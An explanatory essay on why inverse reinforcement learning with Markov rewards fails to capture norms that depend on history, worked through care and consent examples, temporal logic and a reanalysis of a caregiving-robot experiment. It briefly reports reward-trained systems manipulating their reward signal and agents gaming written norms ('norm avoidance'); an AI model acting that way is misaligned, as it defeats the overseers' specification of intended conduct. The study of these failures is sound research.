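# Why learned reward functions can fail to represent norms that extend over time: consent and communication in care

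## What it means for a reward function to represent a norm

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each thing an agent might do in each situation, and IRL methods search for numbers under which the observed behaviour earns close to the highest possible total. Some researchers have proposed IRL as a way for machines to learn human values by watching people. But people follow norms as well as preferences. A norm is a standard for what an agent must, may or must not do, whatever its own goals. Many norms extend over time, meaning that whether someone keeps them depends on the order or timing of events and can't be judged from any single moment.

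A care worker is washing a patient who says "stop", so she puts down the cloth. Ten minutes later the patient is lying quietly with the wash half finished, and nothing visible in the room shows that there was a refusal. The worker still doesn't resume, because the patient has not taken the refusal back. Next door, a second patient is lying just as quietly with the wash half finished, but her worker stopped only to fetch a towel and should carry on. The right action differs between the two rooms even though they look the same.

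If a machine learns a reward by watching these two workers and then acts to maximize that reward, will it hold off where the first worker did and carry on where the second did? The same difficulty arises outside care. *AI Ethics* (2017), a blog post by the computer scientist Daniel Kasenberg, gives the example of rent, which a tenant owes today only if she has not already paid it this month.

### States, rewards and policies

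The usual model for such questions is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) defines an MDP as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state $s_0$, a transition function $P(s,a,s')$ giving the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, a discount factor $\gamma$, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$. The state is the model's description of the present situation. For the washing, it might list where the patient is, how much remains to do, and whether the worker is holding the cloth.

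At each step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the world moves to $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives $R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. Its aim is to make the expected value of the discounted sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies strictly between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

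A Markov reward depends only on the present state, the action and the next state. A state-only reward is narrower and ignores the action. Neither can depend on what a patient said ten minutes ago unless the state includes it.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy chooses an action based only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use the whole sequence of states and actions so far. Either kind can be deterministic, specifying a single action each time, or can assign probabilities to several actions. If the state includes only what can be observed in the room at that moment, the two care workers are following a history-dependent policy.

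One theorem about these models does most of the work in what follows. In a finite MDP with discounting and a Markov reward, at least one optimal policy is both stationary and deterministic. To see why, let $V(s)$ be the best expected total that any agent can collect from state $s$ onwards. It satisfies Bellman's equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')]$$

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its older counterpart in econometrics, gives the standard argument. The right-hand side defines an operation that turns one guess at $V$ into another. Because the operation multiplies future values by $\gamma$, it brings any two guesses closer together, and repeating it moves every guess towards a single solution. The agent can then choose an action that attains the maximum in each state $s$ by looking only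 at $s$. Memory cannot improve on that choice, because the probabilities and rewards from $s$ onwards are the same however the agent got there.

The words "at least one" matter because a history-dependent policy can also be optimal under a Markov reward, but only when actions tie for the maximum. An agent can then switch between the tied actions, or choose between them based on something that happened last week, without doing any worse. An agent that ignores history and always takes the same one of the tied actions does equally well.

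### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a given reward, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this. The learner has an MDP without its reward function and a set of trajectories (records of states and actions) from a demonstrator, and looks for a reward that would make those trajectories close to optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave three algorithms for this. Two assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's entire policy, and the third works from a finite set of trajectories. They also found that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal, a problem they named degeneracy, which the field still faces. To address it, they used a heuristic that prefers rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

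Later methods choose differently among the candidates. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward function, without recovering that function. Maximum-entropy methods, which Rawat and Rust trace to work by Ziebart and colleagues from 2008 onwards, look for the policy that matches certain averages of the demonstrator's behaviour and is otherwise as random as possible. This policy gives better actions a higher probability. The probabilities still depend only on the present state, so the randomness adds no memory and does not remove the limit set by the theorem above.

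Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps application that fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. To their knowledge, it is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning.

The idea of using IRL to teach machines values is about a decade old. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an article that accompanied an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) pointed out that it would be hard to write a utility function that covers a body of law. They also expected that very capable systems trained on a reward signal would try to manipulate it. A system that learned values at runtime might avoid the first problem, and they wrote that IRL "may offer a viable approach". Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) responded to this cautious suggestion,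 one of many research topics in the article, in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*. They argued, among other things, that IRL by itself cannot capture norms whose requirements depend on what happened earlier.

### Writing a norm down

Testing a claim like that requires a way to state norms without already assuming a reward. Kasenberg and colleagues use linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences. Its basic units are simple propositions that are true or false in each state, such as "the worker is washing the patient". LTL joins these with "not", "and", "or" and "if", and adds four operators for time.

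| Operator | True now if | A sentence from care |
|---|---|---|
| $X\,p$ (next) | $p$ holds at the next step | At the next step the cloth is back in the basin. |
| $G\,p$ (always) | $p$ holds now and at every later step | The call button is always within the patient's reach. |
| $F\,p$ (eventually) | $p$ holds now or at some later step | The patient eventually gets her evening tablets. |
| $p\,U\,q$ (until) | $q$ holds at some point, and $p$ holds until then | The bed rail stays up until a second worker arrives. |

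"Until" is stronger here than in everyday English, because it includes a promise that $q$ will happen. Take "no washing until the patient agrees". If the patient never agrees again, that formula is false, although the worker has done nothing wrong. The norm about refusal therefore needs a second clause:

$$G\big(\textit{stop}\rightarrow X\big((\neg\textit{wash}\;U\;\textit{agree})\lor G\,\neg\textit{wash}\big)\big)$$

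Whenever the patient says "stop", then from the next step on there is either no washing until she agrees, or no washing at all.

Following this norm takes very little memory. An automaton is a finite machine that reads events one by one and keeps only the part of the history that matters to a norm. The automaton for refusal has two states, "open" and "refused". The word "stop" moves it from "open" to "refused", the patient's agreement moves it back, and no other event changes its state. One bit is therefore enough, however long the history is. Full LTL requires a more complex automaton that can accept or reject infinite sequences (Kasenberg and colleagues use deterministic Rabin automata), but it too keeps only what matters to the norm.

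Pairing each state of the MDP with each condition of the automaton then gives a larger MDP, the product MDP, in which "quiet patient, half washed, open" and "quiet patient, half washed, refused" are different states. Kasenberg and colleagues note that the policy that best keeps a norm generally depends on the entire history in the original MDP but is stationary in the product MDP.

A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs rewards. The one for the washing could subtract 10 for each step of washing in the state "refused" and 1 for each step of leaving an unwashed patient alone in the state "open". The same action in the same visible scene can therefore receive different rewards, so the reward is Markov only if the state includes the automaton's state as well as the room's. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, mention reward machines and LTL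 as ways of specifying a task that go beyond the plain rewards they study.

### Sufficient and exact rewards

A policy obeys a norm if there is no chance that following the policy leads to a breach. A natural first proposal is that a reward function represents a norm if at least one of its optimal policies obeys the norm.

Requiring only that the careful workers' policy be optimal is much too weak. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, including theirs and the policy of washing patients whatever they say. The zero reward therefore meets the requirement for this norm and for any other norm an agent could keep. A learner could watch a year of flawless care and still meet the requirement by returning zero. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that the zero reward is always a solution to the IRL problem, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using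 Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) makes the same point about the current state of the method.

The better test is whether every optimal policy obeys the norm. A reward function that passes is called a *sufficient reward*. A machine that maximises a sufficient reward obeys the norm whichever optimal policy it follows.

For a given description of the state, a sufficient Markov reward exists exactly when some deterministic stationary policy, which needs no memory beyond that description, obeys the norm. If a sufficient reward exists, every optimal policy under it obeys the norm, and by the theorem at least one of those policies is deterministic and stationary. Conversely, if a deterministic stationary policy obeys the norm, we can construct a sufficient reward by giving the agent 1 whenever it does what that policy would do and 0 otherwise. Only an agent that follows the policy at every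 step gets the maximum return, $1/(1-\gamma)$, so every optimal policy behaves as that policy does and obeys the norm.

That construction is somewhat circular, since it rewards imitating a policy one already has. Rawat and Rust describe a similar case in IRL. If the reward is the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probabilities, the maximum-entropy model fits her behaviour perfectly, but the reward generally differs from her true one. Still, the construction shows that a suitable reward always exists once the state contains enough information. The open question is whether a learner would find it.

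In the case of the two rooms, a reward that punishes all washing is sufficient for the norm about refusal alone, because a worker who never washes anybody obeys it. But if workers also have a duty to finish washing patients who have not refused, the same visible scene requires washing after one history and restraint after another. No stationary policy based only on what is visible in the room can do both, so no Markov reward based only on that information is sufficient. Adding the automaton's one bit to the state solves this problem.

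An *exact reward* meets a stricter standard, in which the optimal policies are all the policies that obey the norm and no others. Abel and colleagues use nearly the same idea. They start with a set of acceptable policies and look for a reward that makes every policy in the set optimal and every other policy strictly worse. They prove that for some environments and sets, no Markov reward does this, and they give an efficient procedure that either finds such a reward or shows that none exists.

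One of their abstract examples can be applied to care. A worker makes a morning round and an evening round, and must look in on a certain patient on at least one of them. The norm permits three routines: both rounds, mornings only, and evenings only. A reward for each visit is sufficient, since it makes visiting on both rounds the only optimal routine. But if the state contains only the time of day, no Markov reward is exact. If "both rounds" and "mornings only" are both optimal, visiting and skipping must tie in the evening. If "evenings only" is optimal as well, they must also tie in the morning. Skipping both rounds is then optimal too, which the norm forbids. Adding a little memory helps here too, because if the state also includes whether the worker visited that morning, a reward that only penalizes skipping the evening visit after a skipped morning is exact.

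A sufficient reward function is enough to keep a machine's conduct within a norm. The function must also be exact if someone wants to learn the norm by inspecting it. A supervisor who inspected the reward for visits would wrongly conclude that the worker had to visit twice a day.

### Four ways to miss a norm

A machine that maximises a learned reward may break a norm for quite different reasons. The failures look alike to someone at the bedside but need different remedies, so it helps to name each reason.

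*Missing history* is the failure in the two rooms. The norm depends on a fact about the past that the state leaves out, so no reward function defined on that state is adequate. More demonstrations or different reward values do not help. An adequate reward function would exist if the state included the fact, so the solution is to add memory, using an automaton or something that does the same job.

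With *too narrow a reward class*, the state contains everything the norm needs, but no reward the learner considers can represent the norm. Suppose a worker must visit a patient at eight and knock as she goes in, and knocking leaves no trace in the state. A state-only reward gives the same total whether or not she knocks, so if entering with a knock is optimal, entering without one is too. A reward that can depend on the action solves this with a small bonus for knocking. Researchers still have a reason to accept the state-only restriction. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 method by Fu and colleagues that provably recovers the true reward, up to a constant, in a form that carries over to new environments. The proof assumes a deterministic world and a reward that does not depend on the action.

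A norm can also be *undetermined by the demonstrations*. This happens when a sufficient reward exists and the learner can choose it, but the observed behaviour fits other rewards equally well. For example, if a worker washes patients for a month and none of them says "stop", the demonstrations don't show whether the worker would respect a refusal.

A subtler ambiguity remains even when the learner has seen what the demonstrator does in every state. Take any function $h$ of the state and add $\gamma h(s')-h(s)$ to the reward for each transition. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only $-h(s_0)$, which no action can change, so the optimal policies stay the same. If the learner writes its reward in terms of state and action alone, it has to average the added term over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities during the demonstrations. The averaged reward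 explains the demonstrator's behaviour just as well, but it can lead to different behaviour once the environment changes, such as when the patient moves to another ward. More varied evidence can help. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that watching the same agent in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant.

The last failure can occur even when the state is complete. A norm is *traded away* when the reward function penalizes breaching it but rewards something else more. If a patient refuses when one step of a wash remains, continuing carries a penalty of 5, and finishing earns a reward of 8, then a machine that ignores the refusal gains 3. A larger penalty would have prevented this. Arnold and colleagues give an example with this structure, though they use it to argue that a learner who watches a thief will learn to steal. An agent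 in a shop can pay 30 dollars for a trinket it values at 60, or steal the trinket and risk a penalty of 100. The state contains every relevant detail, including whether the agent has paid. If the chance of detection is one in ten, and we ignore a small penalty for time spent in the shop, stealing yields 50 on average and buying yields 30. The penalty for being caught would have to exceed 300 for buying to yield more.

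## Two duties that meet in the same state

Arnold and colleagues make their case about history with an MDP of only three states and two norms. The first norm is that whenever $p$ holds, the agent must bring about $q$ at the next step and then $r$. The second is that whenever $s$ holds, the agent must bring about $q$ at the next step and then something other than $r$. In LTL these are

$$G\big(p\rightarrow X(q\land X\,r)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad G\big(s\rightarrow X(q\land X\,\neg r)\big)$$

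A simple care routine has the same structure as this abstract example. A robot reads a patient's notes at a desk, disinfects its hands at a basin, and attends to the patient at the bedside. After reading the notes, it must disinfect its hands and then go to the patient. After attending to the patient, it must disinfect its hands and then go somewhere other than the bedside. The robot uses the basin in both procedures.

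| State | What holds there | In the care routine | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | $p$ | at the desk, reading the notes | $a_0$ leads to $s_1$ |
| $s_1$ | $q$ | at the basin | $a_1$ leads to $s_2$, $a_2$ leads to $s_0$ |
| $s_2$ | $r$ and $s$ | at the bedside, attending to the patient | $a_0$ leads to $s_1$ |

Every action has a fixed outcome. If the robot starts at the desk, only one route satisfies both norms: desk, basin, bedside, basin, desk, and so on. The correct action at the basin therefore alternates between $a_1$ and $a_2$, although the basin looks the same on every visit.

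### Why no reward is sufficient

From the basin the robot can make two round trips, one to the bedside and one to the desk. Each takes two steps and ends at the basin again. Counted from the moment the robot leaves the basin, they are worth

$$A=R(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\gamma R(s_2,a_0,s_1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad B=R(s_1,a_2,s_0)+\gamma R(s_0,a_0,s_1)$$

The robot's total discounted reward from its first visit to the basin onwards is $c_0+\gamma^2c_1+\gamma^4c_2+\dots$, where each $c_k$ is $A$ for a trip to the bedside and $B$ for a trip to the desk. Only $A$ and $B$ affect the robot's choices, whatever reward function a learner picks.

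If $A$ is larger, the only optimal behaviour is to go to the bedside every time. If $B$ is larger, the only optimal behaviour is to go to the desk every time. If they are equal, all behaviour is optimal, including both of these. In every case at least one optimal policy breaks a norm, so no reward on states, actions and next states is sufficient.

Arnold and colleagues give a shorter argument, based on the theorem about stationary policies. No deterministic stationary policy obeys both norms, so they conclude that no reward function captures the norm-abiding behaviour. They are right if capturing the behaviour requires a sufficient reward, but when $A=B$ the correct route is still optimal, tied with the wrong ones.

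### How often a robot without memory fails

They also claim that every stationary policy, deterministic or random, violates the norms 50 percent of the time at $s_1$. The true figure is higher for most policies.

Suppose the robot takes $a_1$ at the basin with probability $x$, independently on each visit. If it took $a_1$ last time, it has come back from the bedside and must now take $a_2$. If it took $a_2$ last time, it has come back from the desk and must now take $a_1$. The correct action is always the opposite of the robot's previous one, so after the first visit the robot fails exactly when it repeats itself. The probability of that is

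$$x^2+(1-x)^2=\tfrac12+2\left(x-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

The failure rate is one half only at $x=\tfrac12$. At $x=0.9$ it is 82 percent, and for a deterministic policy it is 100 percent. A robot that always takes $a_1$ gets its first visit right, then shuttles between the basin and the patient, failing on every later visit. A robot that always takes $a_2$ fails on every visit, including the first, and never sees the patient.

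The 50 percent figure correctly gives the chance that the learned policy would choose differently from the demonstrator on a recorded visit to the basin. The right action is $a_1$ on half of those visits and $a_2$ on the other half, so the chance is one half for every $x$. But when a robot acts on its own, what it does on one visit changes what is right on the next, so a policy that matches half of the recorded choices can still fail every time it is used.

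Because the demonstrator takes $a_1$ on about half of its visits, a maximum-entropy learner would settle near $x=\tfrac12$, the best a robot without memory can do. If the engineer then has the robot maximise the fitted reward, even a tiny gap between $A$ and $B$ makes it choose the same action every time, and the failure rate rises from about 50 percent to 100 percent.

Researchers knew this structure long before anyone applied it to norms. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) describes an agent that has two actions and can't tell two states apart. The right action gives a reward of $R$, the wrong one gives $-R$, and the right action is always the opposite of the last action taken. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best deterministic policy without memory receives $R$ once and then $-R$ forever, for a total of $-8R$.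 Choosing by a fair coin toss gives 0 on average, and strict alternation gives at least $8R$. Singh and colleagues recommended random policies for agents without memory, and set alternation aside because it requires memory.

Their example involves no norms and no demonstrator. The problem comes from how the state is described, and it affects an agent given its reward function by a designer just as much as one that infers it. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem.

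### One remembered bit

If the state also records whether the robot came to the basin from the desk or from the bedside, the basin becomes two states, and a reward function can treat them differently. It can give 1 for taking $a_1$ after the desk, 1 for taking $a_2$ after the bedside, and 0 for everything else. The robot visits the basin every second step whatever it does, so it can never make up the reward it loses by a wrong turn. The correct route is therefore the only optimal behaviour. It is also the only behaviour that obeys both norms, so the reward is exact as well as sufficient.

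Scoring whole histories would also work. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) describes reward functions $R(\tau)$ that assign a number to an entire trajectory $\tau$, and such a function could subtract something for each wrong turn. The example therefore shows a limit only of Markov rewards on a state that leaves out too much. In *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (2018), a summary of his doctoral work, Kasenberg puts the claim more cautiously than the 2017 paper did, writing that reward-based approaches "may be incapable" of representing temporally complex norms.

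### Moral splitting and moral grouping

Arnold and colleagues expect the objection that their example is contrived and that a real agent would have the information it needs. They answer that an agent ready for every conceivable norm would need its entire history in the state. It would then never be in the same state twice, and nothing it learned in one state would carry over to another. Even in the care routine, a robot that has made twenty binary choices at the basin has one of $2^{20}$ possible histories, more than a million, although applying the two norms requires only one distinction among them.

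Arnold and colleagues name two solutions. *Moral grouping* starts with detailed states and merges those that are morally similar. *Moral splitting* starts with sparse states and divides those that look identical but differ in morally relevant history. In the care routine, both produce two versions of the basin. They argue that the information for either operation must come from outside IRL.

When someone has already written the norm down, splitting the state is routine. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) study planning problems in which the reward depends on the sequence of past states. In one example, a health-care robot earns a reward for making sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Another example rewards only the first time a goal is achieved, which requires one extra bit to record whether that has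 already happened. They warn that building the larger set of states by hand can be very difficult, so their software builds it from a formula in temporal logic. They also try to keep the set small, since many planning methods slow down as the number of states grows. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) identifies the main question as how to make the rewards Markovian while adding as little as possible to the state.

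All of this work starts from a formula, but an IRL learner has only behaviour. Someone would have to tell it which past events matter, and that person would already know much of the norm. So the claim about splitting is strong when nobody has stated the norm in advance. The phrase "external to IRL" means less than it seems to, because IRL by definition takes the set of states as given. A larger system might still be able to learn the split and the reward together, as some later algorithms try to do.

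### The argument about accountability

The formal example is a small part of the 2017 paper, which is mostly about accountability. Arnold and colleagues argue that people judge an action by intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactuals, and that a machine can't recover all of this from behaviour alone. They imagine someone opening a fire hydrant. The person may intend only to get water out, or may be doing it to save a house. During a drought, the same act may conflict with a restriction on water use. A full account would also cover what else the person could have done, and what they would have done in different circumstances.

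They want machines to be able to give such accounts. A robot standing in a line might explain how it learned to do so, say that it is waiting for a ticket, or describe how lines work. These explanations answer different questions, and a record of the robot's movements doesn't distinguish them.

Most of the complaint about accountability doesn't depend on the three-state example. With the extra bit, the robot makes no mistakes at the basin, but it has learned only a set of numbers attached to transitions. A nurse who asks why it washed its hands and walked away can't get a reason from those numbers. The complaint still applies when the bit is added, and would apply even if every norm concerned a single moment, so the example doesn't support it.

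Some of Arnold and colleagues' wider points are weaker than they look. They note that calling a nurse and rushing over to hold a patient's hand are different behaviours that can fulfil the same norm, but a reward function can often allow for this by scoring the two actions equally. An engineer can also use the reward function to answer some counterfactuals, by computing what the robot would do from a state it has never visited, although the answer may be wrong if the demonstrations covered nothing similar. Learning from bad examples is, as they grant, a problem for any method that learns morality by observation, so a system that inferred explicit norms by watching shoplifters would have it too.

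They propose a hybrid agent that stores norms as logical statements and pursues reward only among the choices that satisfy those norms as far as possible. They illustrate it with a grid of nine squares and two goals. The goal in the upper-left corner is easier to reach, but a norm forbids it, so the agent learns to go to the other one. A large enough penalty for entering the corner would have the same effect, so the grid doesn't show that rewards are inadequate. The hybrid has an advantage when a reward might outweigh a penalty, because the agent considers reward only after the norms. It also handles the care routine, since software can build the two versions of the basin from the two formulas.

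*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) develops a related design in which a "restraining bolt" imposes temporal-logic rules on a learning agent. The agent can learn to conform even though its own state description lacks the features needed to evaluate the rules. In effect, the bolt supplies the moral splitting from outside the agent.

Explicit norms also have drawbacks. The planner in Kasenberg and Scheutz's *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) needs someone to supply the formulas and their weights, and it assumes complete knowledge of how actions change the world. The time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the number of norms. If each norm requires one bit, twenty norms can multiply the number of states by $2^{20}$, which is also the number of possible histories after twenty visits to the basin. But this factor stays fixed as the robot keeps working, while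 the number of histories doubles with each visit.

Researchers are still pursuing hybrids. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, combines a reinforcement learner with advisers that represent different stakeholders and use formal argumentation to work out which norms apply in a given context. He notes that people often have to write such norms by hand, and proposes an algorithm to extract the reasons for exceptions from data. Written norms are easier to inspect, but he also identifies a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game its norms much as other agents exploit flaws in a reward function.

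### A reply from ethics shaping

In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) claim that their method overcomes the objection about temporally complex norms. A designer writes a reward for the task alone, and the method adds bonuses and penalties based on records of ordinary people pursuing many different goals. The method assumes that most people behave ethically most of the time.

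The method first estimates how people act in each state:

$$\Pr\nolimits_H(a\mid s)\propto C^{\Delta_{s,a}}(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a}\Delta_{s,j}}$$

Here $\Delta_{s,a}$ is the number of times people took action $a$ in state $s$, minus the average count for the actions in that state. $C$ is the level of confidence in the human data, which was 0.95 in the experiments. The agent gets a penalty if it is more likely than people to take an action they almost never take, and a bonus if it is less likely than people to take an action they strongly favour. The size of the penalty or bonus depends on how much the agent's action probabilities differ from the human ones.

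Wu and Lin suggest handling temporally complex norms by keeping the counts for each state in a queue, which adds new items at one end and removes old ones at the other. New human actions then update the estimate, and a norm's bonuses and penalties disappear when the norm does.

At the basin, if the queue for $s_1$ holds equal numbers of $a_1$ and $a_2$, the formula gives each a probability of one half. People neither avoid nor strongly favour either action, so the agent receives no guidance. If the queue holds one more $a_1$ than $a_2$, the probabilities become 0.95 and 0.05, and the method may push the robot towards the bedside on every visit, whichever way it came. The robot needs a record of where it has just been, but the queue only records what people have recently done at the basin.

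So the queue helps with norms that a community adopts or drops over time, which is a different problem from norms whose requirements depend on the agent's own history. Wu and Lin accept the objection to IRL, since they list it among their reasons for seeking another method. But the objection also applies to their own method, because its estimate of human conduct depends only on the present state.

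Their experiments don't test the point either. In one, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten grid to fetch milk, with 16 babies in the way, five of them crying. With ethics shaping, it runs into fewer quiet babies and comforts more crying ones. But the state consists only of the robot's position, so it doesn't record whether the robot has already comforted a baby. In the other two experiments, a car avoids injured cats or picks up elderly people stranded in traffic. The right action there depends on who or what is nearby, not on what the car did earlier.

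## A caregiving robot and consent that lasts until it is withdrawn

In 2018 Kasenberg and colleagues applied the argument about history to a care setting and tested an IRL algorithm on it. In their scenario, a robot looks after an ailing person and should give care if and only if the person wants it. The person only occasionally signals whether they want care, so the robot has to remember the most recent signal.

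The state consists of three propositions. *careGiven* is true if the robot gave care at the previous step. *consentGiven* and *consentWithdrawn* are true if the person gives or withdraws consent, respectively, at the current step. These two signals never occur together, so there are six possible states. The robot has two actions, *care* and *nocare*. At every step, each signal occurs with probability $\varepsilon=0.1$, regardless of what happened before, so on average four steps in five have no signal. In the model, the person never changes their mind without signalling it.

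In LTL, with the names of the signals shortened, the norm is

$$G\big((\textit{given}\rightarrow((X\,\textit{careGiven})\;U\;\textit{withdrawn}))\land(\textit{withdrawn}\rightarrow((\neg X\,\textit{careGiven})\;U\;\textit{given}))\big)$$

In words, whenever the person gives consent, the robot gives care from that step until the person withdraws consent. Whenever the person withdraws consent, the robot gives no care from that step until the person consents again. The "next" operator appears because the state records each action one step late. "Until" also requires every period of consent or refusal to end eventually, which causes no problem here because both signals keep arriving.

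The formula requires nothing of the robot before the first signal. The paper's prose description is stricter, because it allows care only if the last signal was consent. This rules out care for someone who has not yet given a signal.

In each trial, a planner given the formula produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps. An IRL algorithm from the BURLAP software library then inferred a reward and a policy, and the robot followed that policy for another 30 runs of 30 steps. Across 500 trials, the robot took the wrong action on 30 to 70 percent of steps, while a coin toss would have been wrong on about half. Kasenberg and colleagues conclude that the right action depends on information missing from the state, so no policy learned by standard IRL could obey the norm.

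### What the last action reveals

That conclusion is wrong for these six states. The robot can obey the norm by following any signal it receives and otherwise repeating its last action, which *careGiven* records.

| Signal at this step | Robot's last action | Action now |
|---|---|---|
| consent given | either | care |
| consent withdrawn | either | nocare |
| none | care | care |
| none | nocare | nocare |

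At the first signal, the robot takes the right action. At every later step, either a new signal determines the right action or the person's wishes haven't changed, so the previous action is still right. The policy is stationary because it uses only the present state, and it never breaks the norm.

A sufficient reward therefore exists, such as 1 for each action in the table and 0 for any other. The reward is not exact, because the formula would also let the robot start and stop care freely before the first signal. Kasenberg and colleagues correctly point out that the state leaves out the person's current preference, but an obedient robot can infer that preference from its last action.

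Plain imitation, such as the simple program Abbeel and Ng compared with their algorithm, would probably have worked too. That program takes whatever action the expert took in the same state. After the first signal in each run, the demonstrator always takes the same action in any given state. The 30 demonstrations contain 900 steps, so even the rarest of the six states should appear about 45 times.

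### Why the learner failed anyway

Kasenberg and colleagues made each state its own feature, six features in all. Any reward built from those features is a state-only reward.

To see what such a reward can do, let $c$ be 1 if *careGiven* is true and 0 if it is false. Average the reward over the three possible signals:

$$\rho_c=\varepsilon R(c,\textit{given})+\varepsilon R(c,\textit{withdrawn})+(1-2\varepsilon)R(c,\textit{none})$$

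The reward for the present state is the same whichever action the robot takes, so it drops out of the comparison between actions. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, shows this step for state-only rewards in general. The robot's action then determines the value of *careGiven* at the next step, while chance determines the signal. After that the action has no further effect. The expected advantage of giving care over not giving it is therefore

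$$\gamma(\rho_1-\rho_0)$$

This number is the same in all six states. If it is positive, the only optimal policy is to always give care, even at the moment the person withdraws consent. If it is negative, the only optimal policy is to never give care. If it is zero, every policy is optimal. So no state-only reward on these states is sufficient.

This probably explains the error rates, but that is an inference, because the paper does not report the learned rewards or policies. Suppose the learner usually arrived at "always care" or "never care", each run starts in a silent state, and care before the first signal counts as wrong. On average, about five of the 30 steps pass before the first signal, and the other 25 divide evenly between consent and refusal. A robot that never gives care then errs on 12.5 steps, or 42 percent, and one that always gives care errs on 17.5, or 58 percent. The average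 over 30 runs has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so 500 trials should produce results from roughly 30 to 70 percent, which is the reported range.

Methods that match the demonstrator's average behaviour have the same problem. Abbeel and Ng seek a policy whose expected feature counts are close to the expert's. Here, once the first signal has come, the demonstrator gives care half the time, and the next signal is independent of what the demonstrator just did. The demonstrator therefore visits each of the six states exactly as often as a robot that decides whether to give care by tossing a fair coin at every step. That robot matches the demonstrator on every feature, even though it is wrong half the time.

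Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of near-expert performance still holds, but it assumes that the expert's true reward is a weighted sum of the features. The coin-tossing robot earns as much as the demonstrator under any state-only reward, but no such reward represents respect for consent.

Maximum causal entropy IRL would not help either. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. With only the six state features, the advantage of care is the same in every state, so the robot would learn to give care with the same probability whether the person had just consented or just refused.

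Rewards didn't have to be restricted to states. Abbeel and Ng note that rewards on state-action pairs cause no additional difficulty for their algorithms, and the definition of a reward that Kasenberg and colleagues use already allows them. With one feature for each pair, the learner would have twelve features instead of six, and the demonstrator's counts would single out the policy in the table. So the 2018 experiment shows that its reward class was too narrow, but not that the state lacked the history the norm needs.

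### Two versions in which the history really is missing

A small change to the example is enough to rescue the original argument.

One option is to remove *careGiven*, so that the state contains only the current signal. The robot can still react when the person speaks, but in silence it has nothing to go on. Suppose it gives care with probability $x$ on silent steps. The person's last signal was consent on half of those steps and withdrawal on the other half, so the robot is wrong half the time whatever $x$ is. Its overall error rate is

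$$\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{2}=\frac{0.8}{2}=40\text{ percent}$$

No stationary policy obeys the norm, and so no Markov reward on these states is sufficient, however it depends on the action.

The 40 percent figure weights neglect and unwanted care equally. With $x=0$ every error is a failure to help someone who wants help, and with $x=1$ every error is care without consent. The total error rate can also be low when the robot behaves terribly. Suppose consent arrives with probability 0.18 per step and withdrawal with probability 0.02, so that consent is in force 90 percent of the time. A robot that gives care on every silent step is then wrong on only 8 percent of steps. But each time the person withdraws consent, this robot stops for one step and then resumes care unless the person speaks again.

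The other option is to keep *careGiven* but let actions misfire. With probability $\delta$ the robot does the opposite of what it chose, and *careGiven* records what it actually did. The policy of repeating the last action now repeats mistakes as well. Let $e$ be the long-run share of steps on which the robot does the wrong thing. On a step with a signal, it errs with probability $\delta$. On a silent step, it errs either by repeating an earlier error without a misfire or by misfiring after a correct action. Therefore

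$$e=2\varepsilon\delta+(1-2\varepsilon)\big[e(1-\delta)+(1-e)\delta\big]$$

and solving for $e$ gives

$$e=\frac{\delta}{1-(1-2\varepsilon)(1-2\delta)}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the robot is wrong on 17.9 percent of steps. A robot that remembers the last signal always chooses the right action and errs only on the 5 percent of steps when that action misfires. The difference between their error rates grows as the person signals less often.

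| Chance of each signal, $\varepsilon$ | Chance of a misfire, $\delta$ | Errors when repeating the last action | Errors with memory of the last signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 4.6% | 1% |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 17.9% | 5% |
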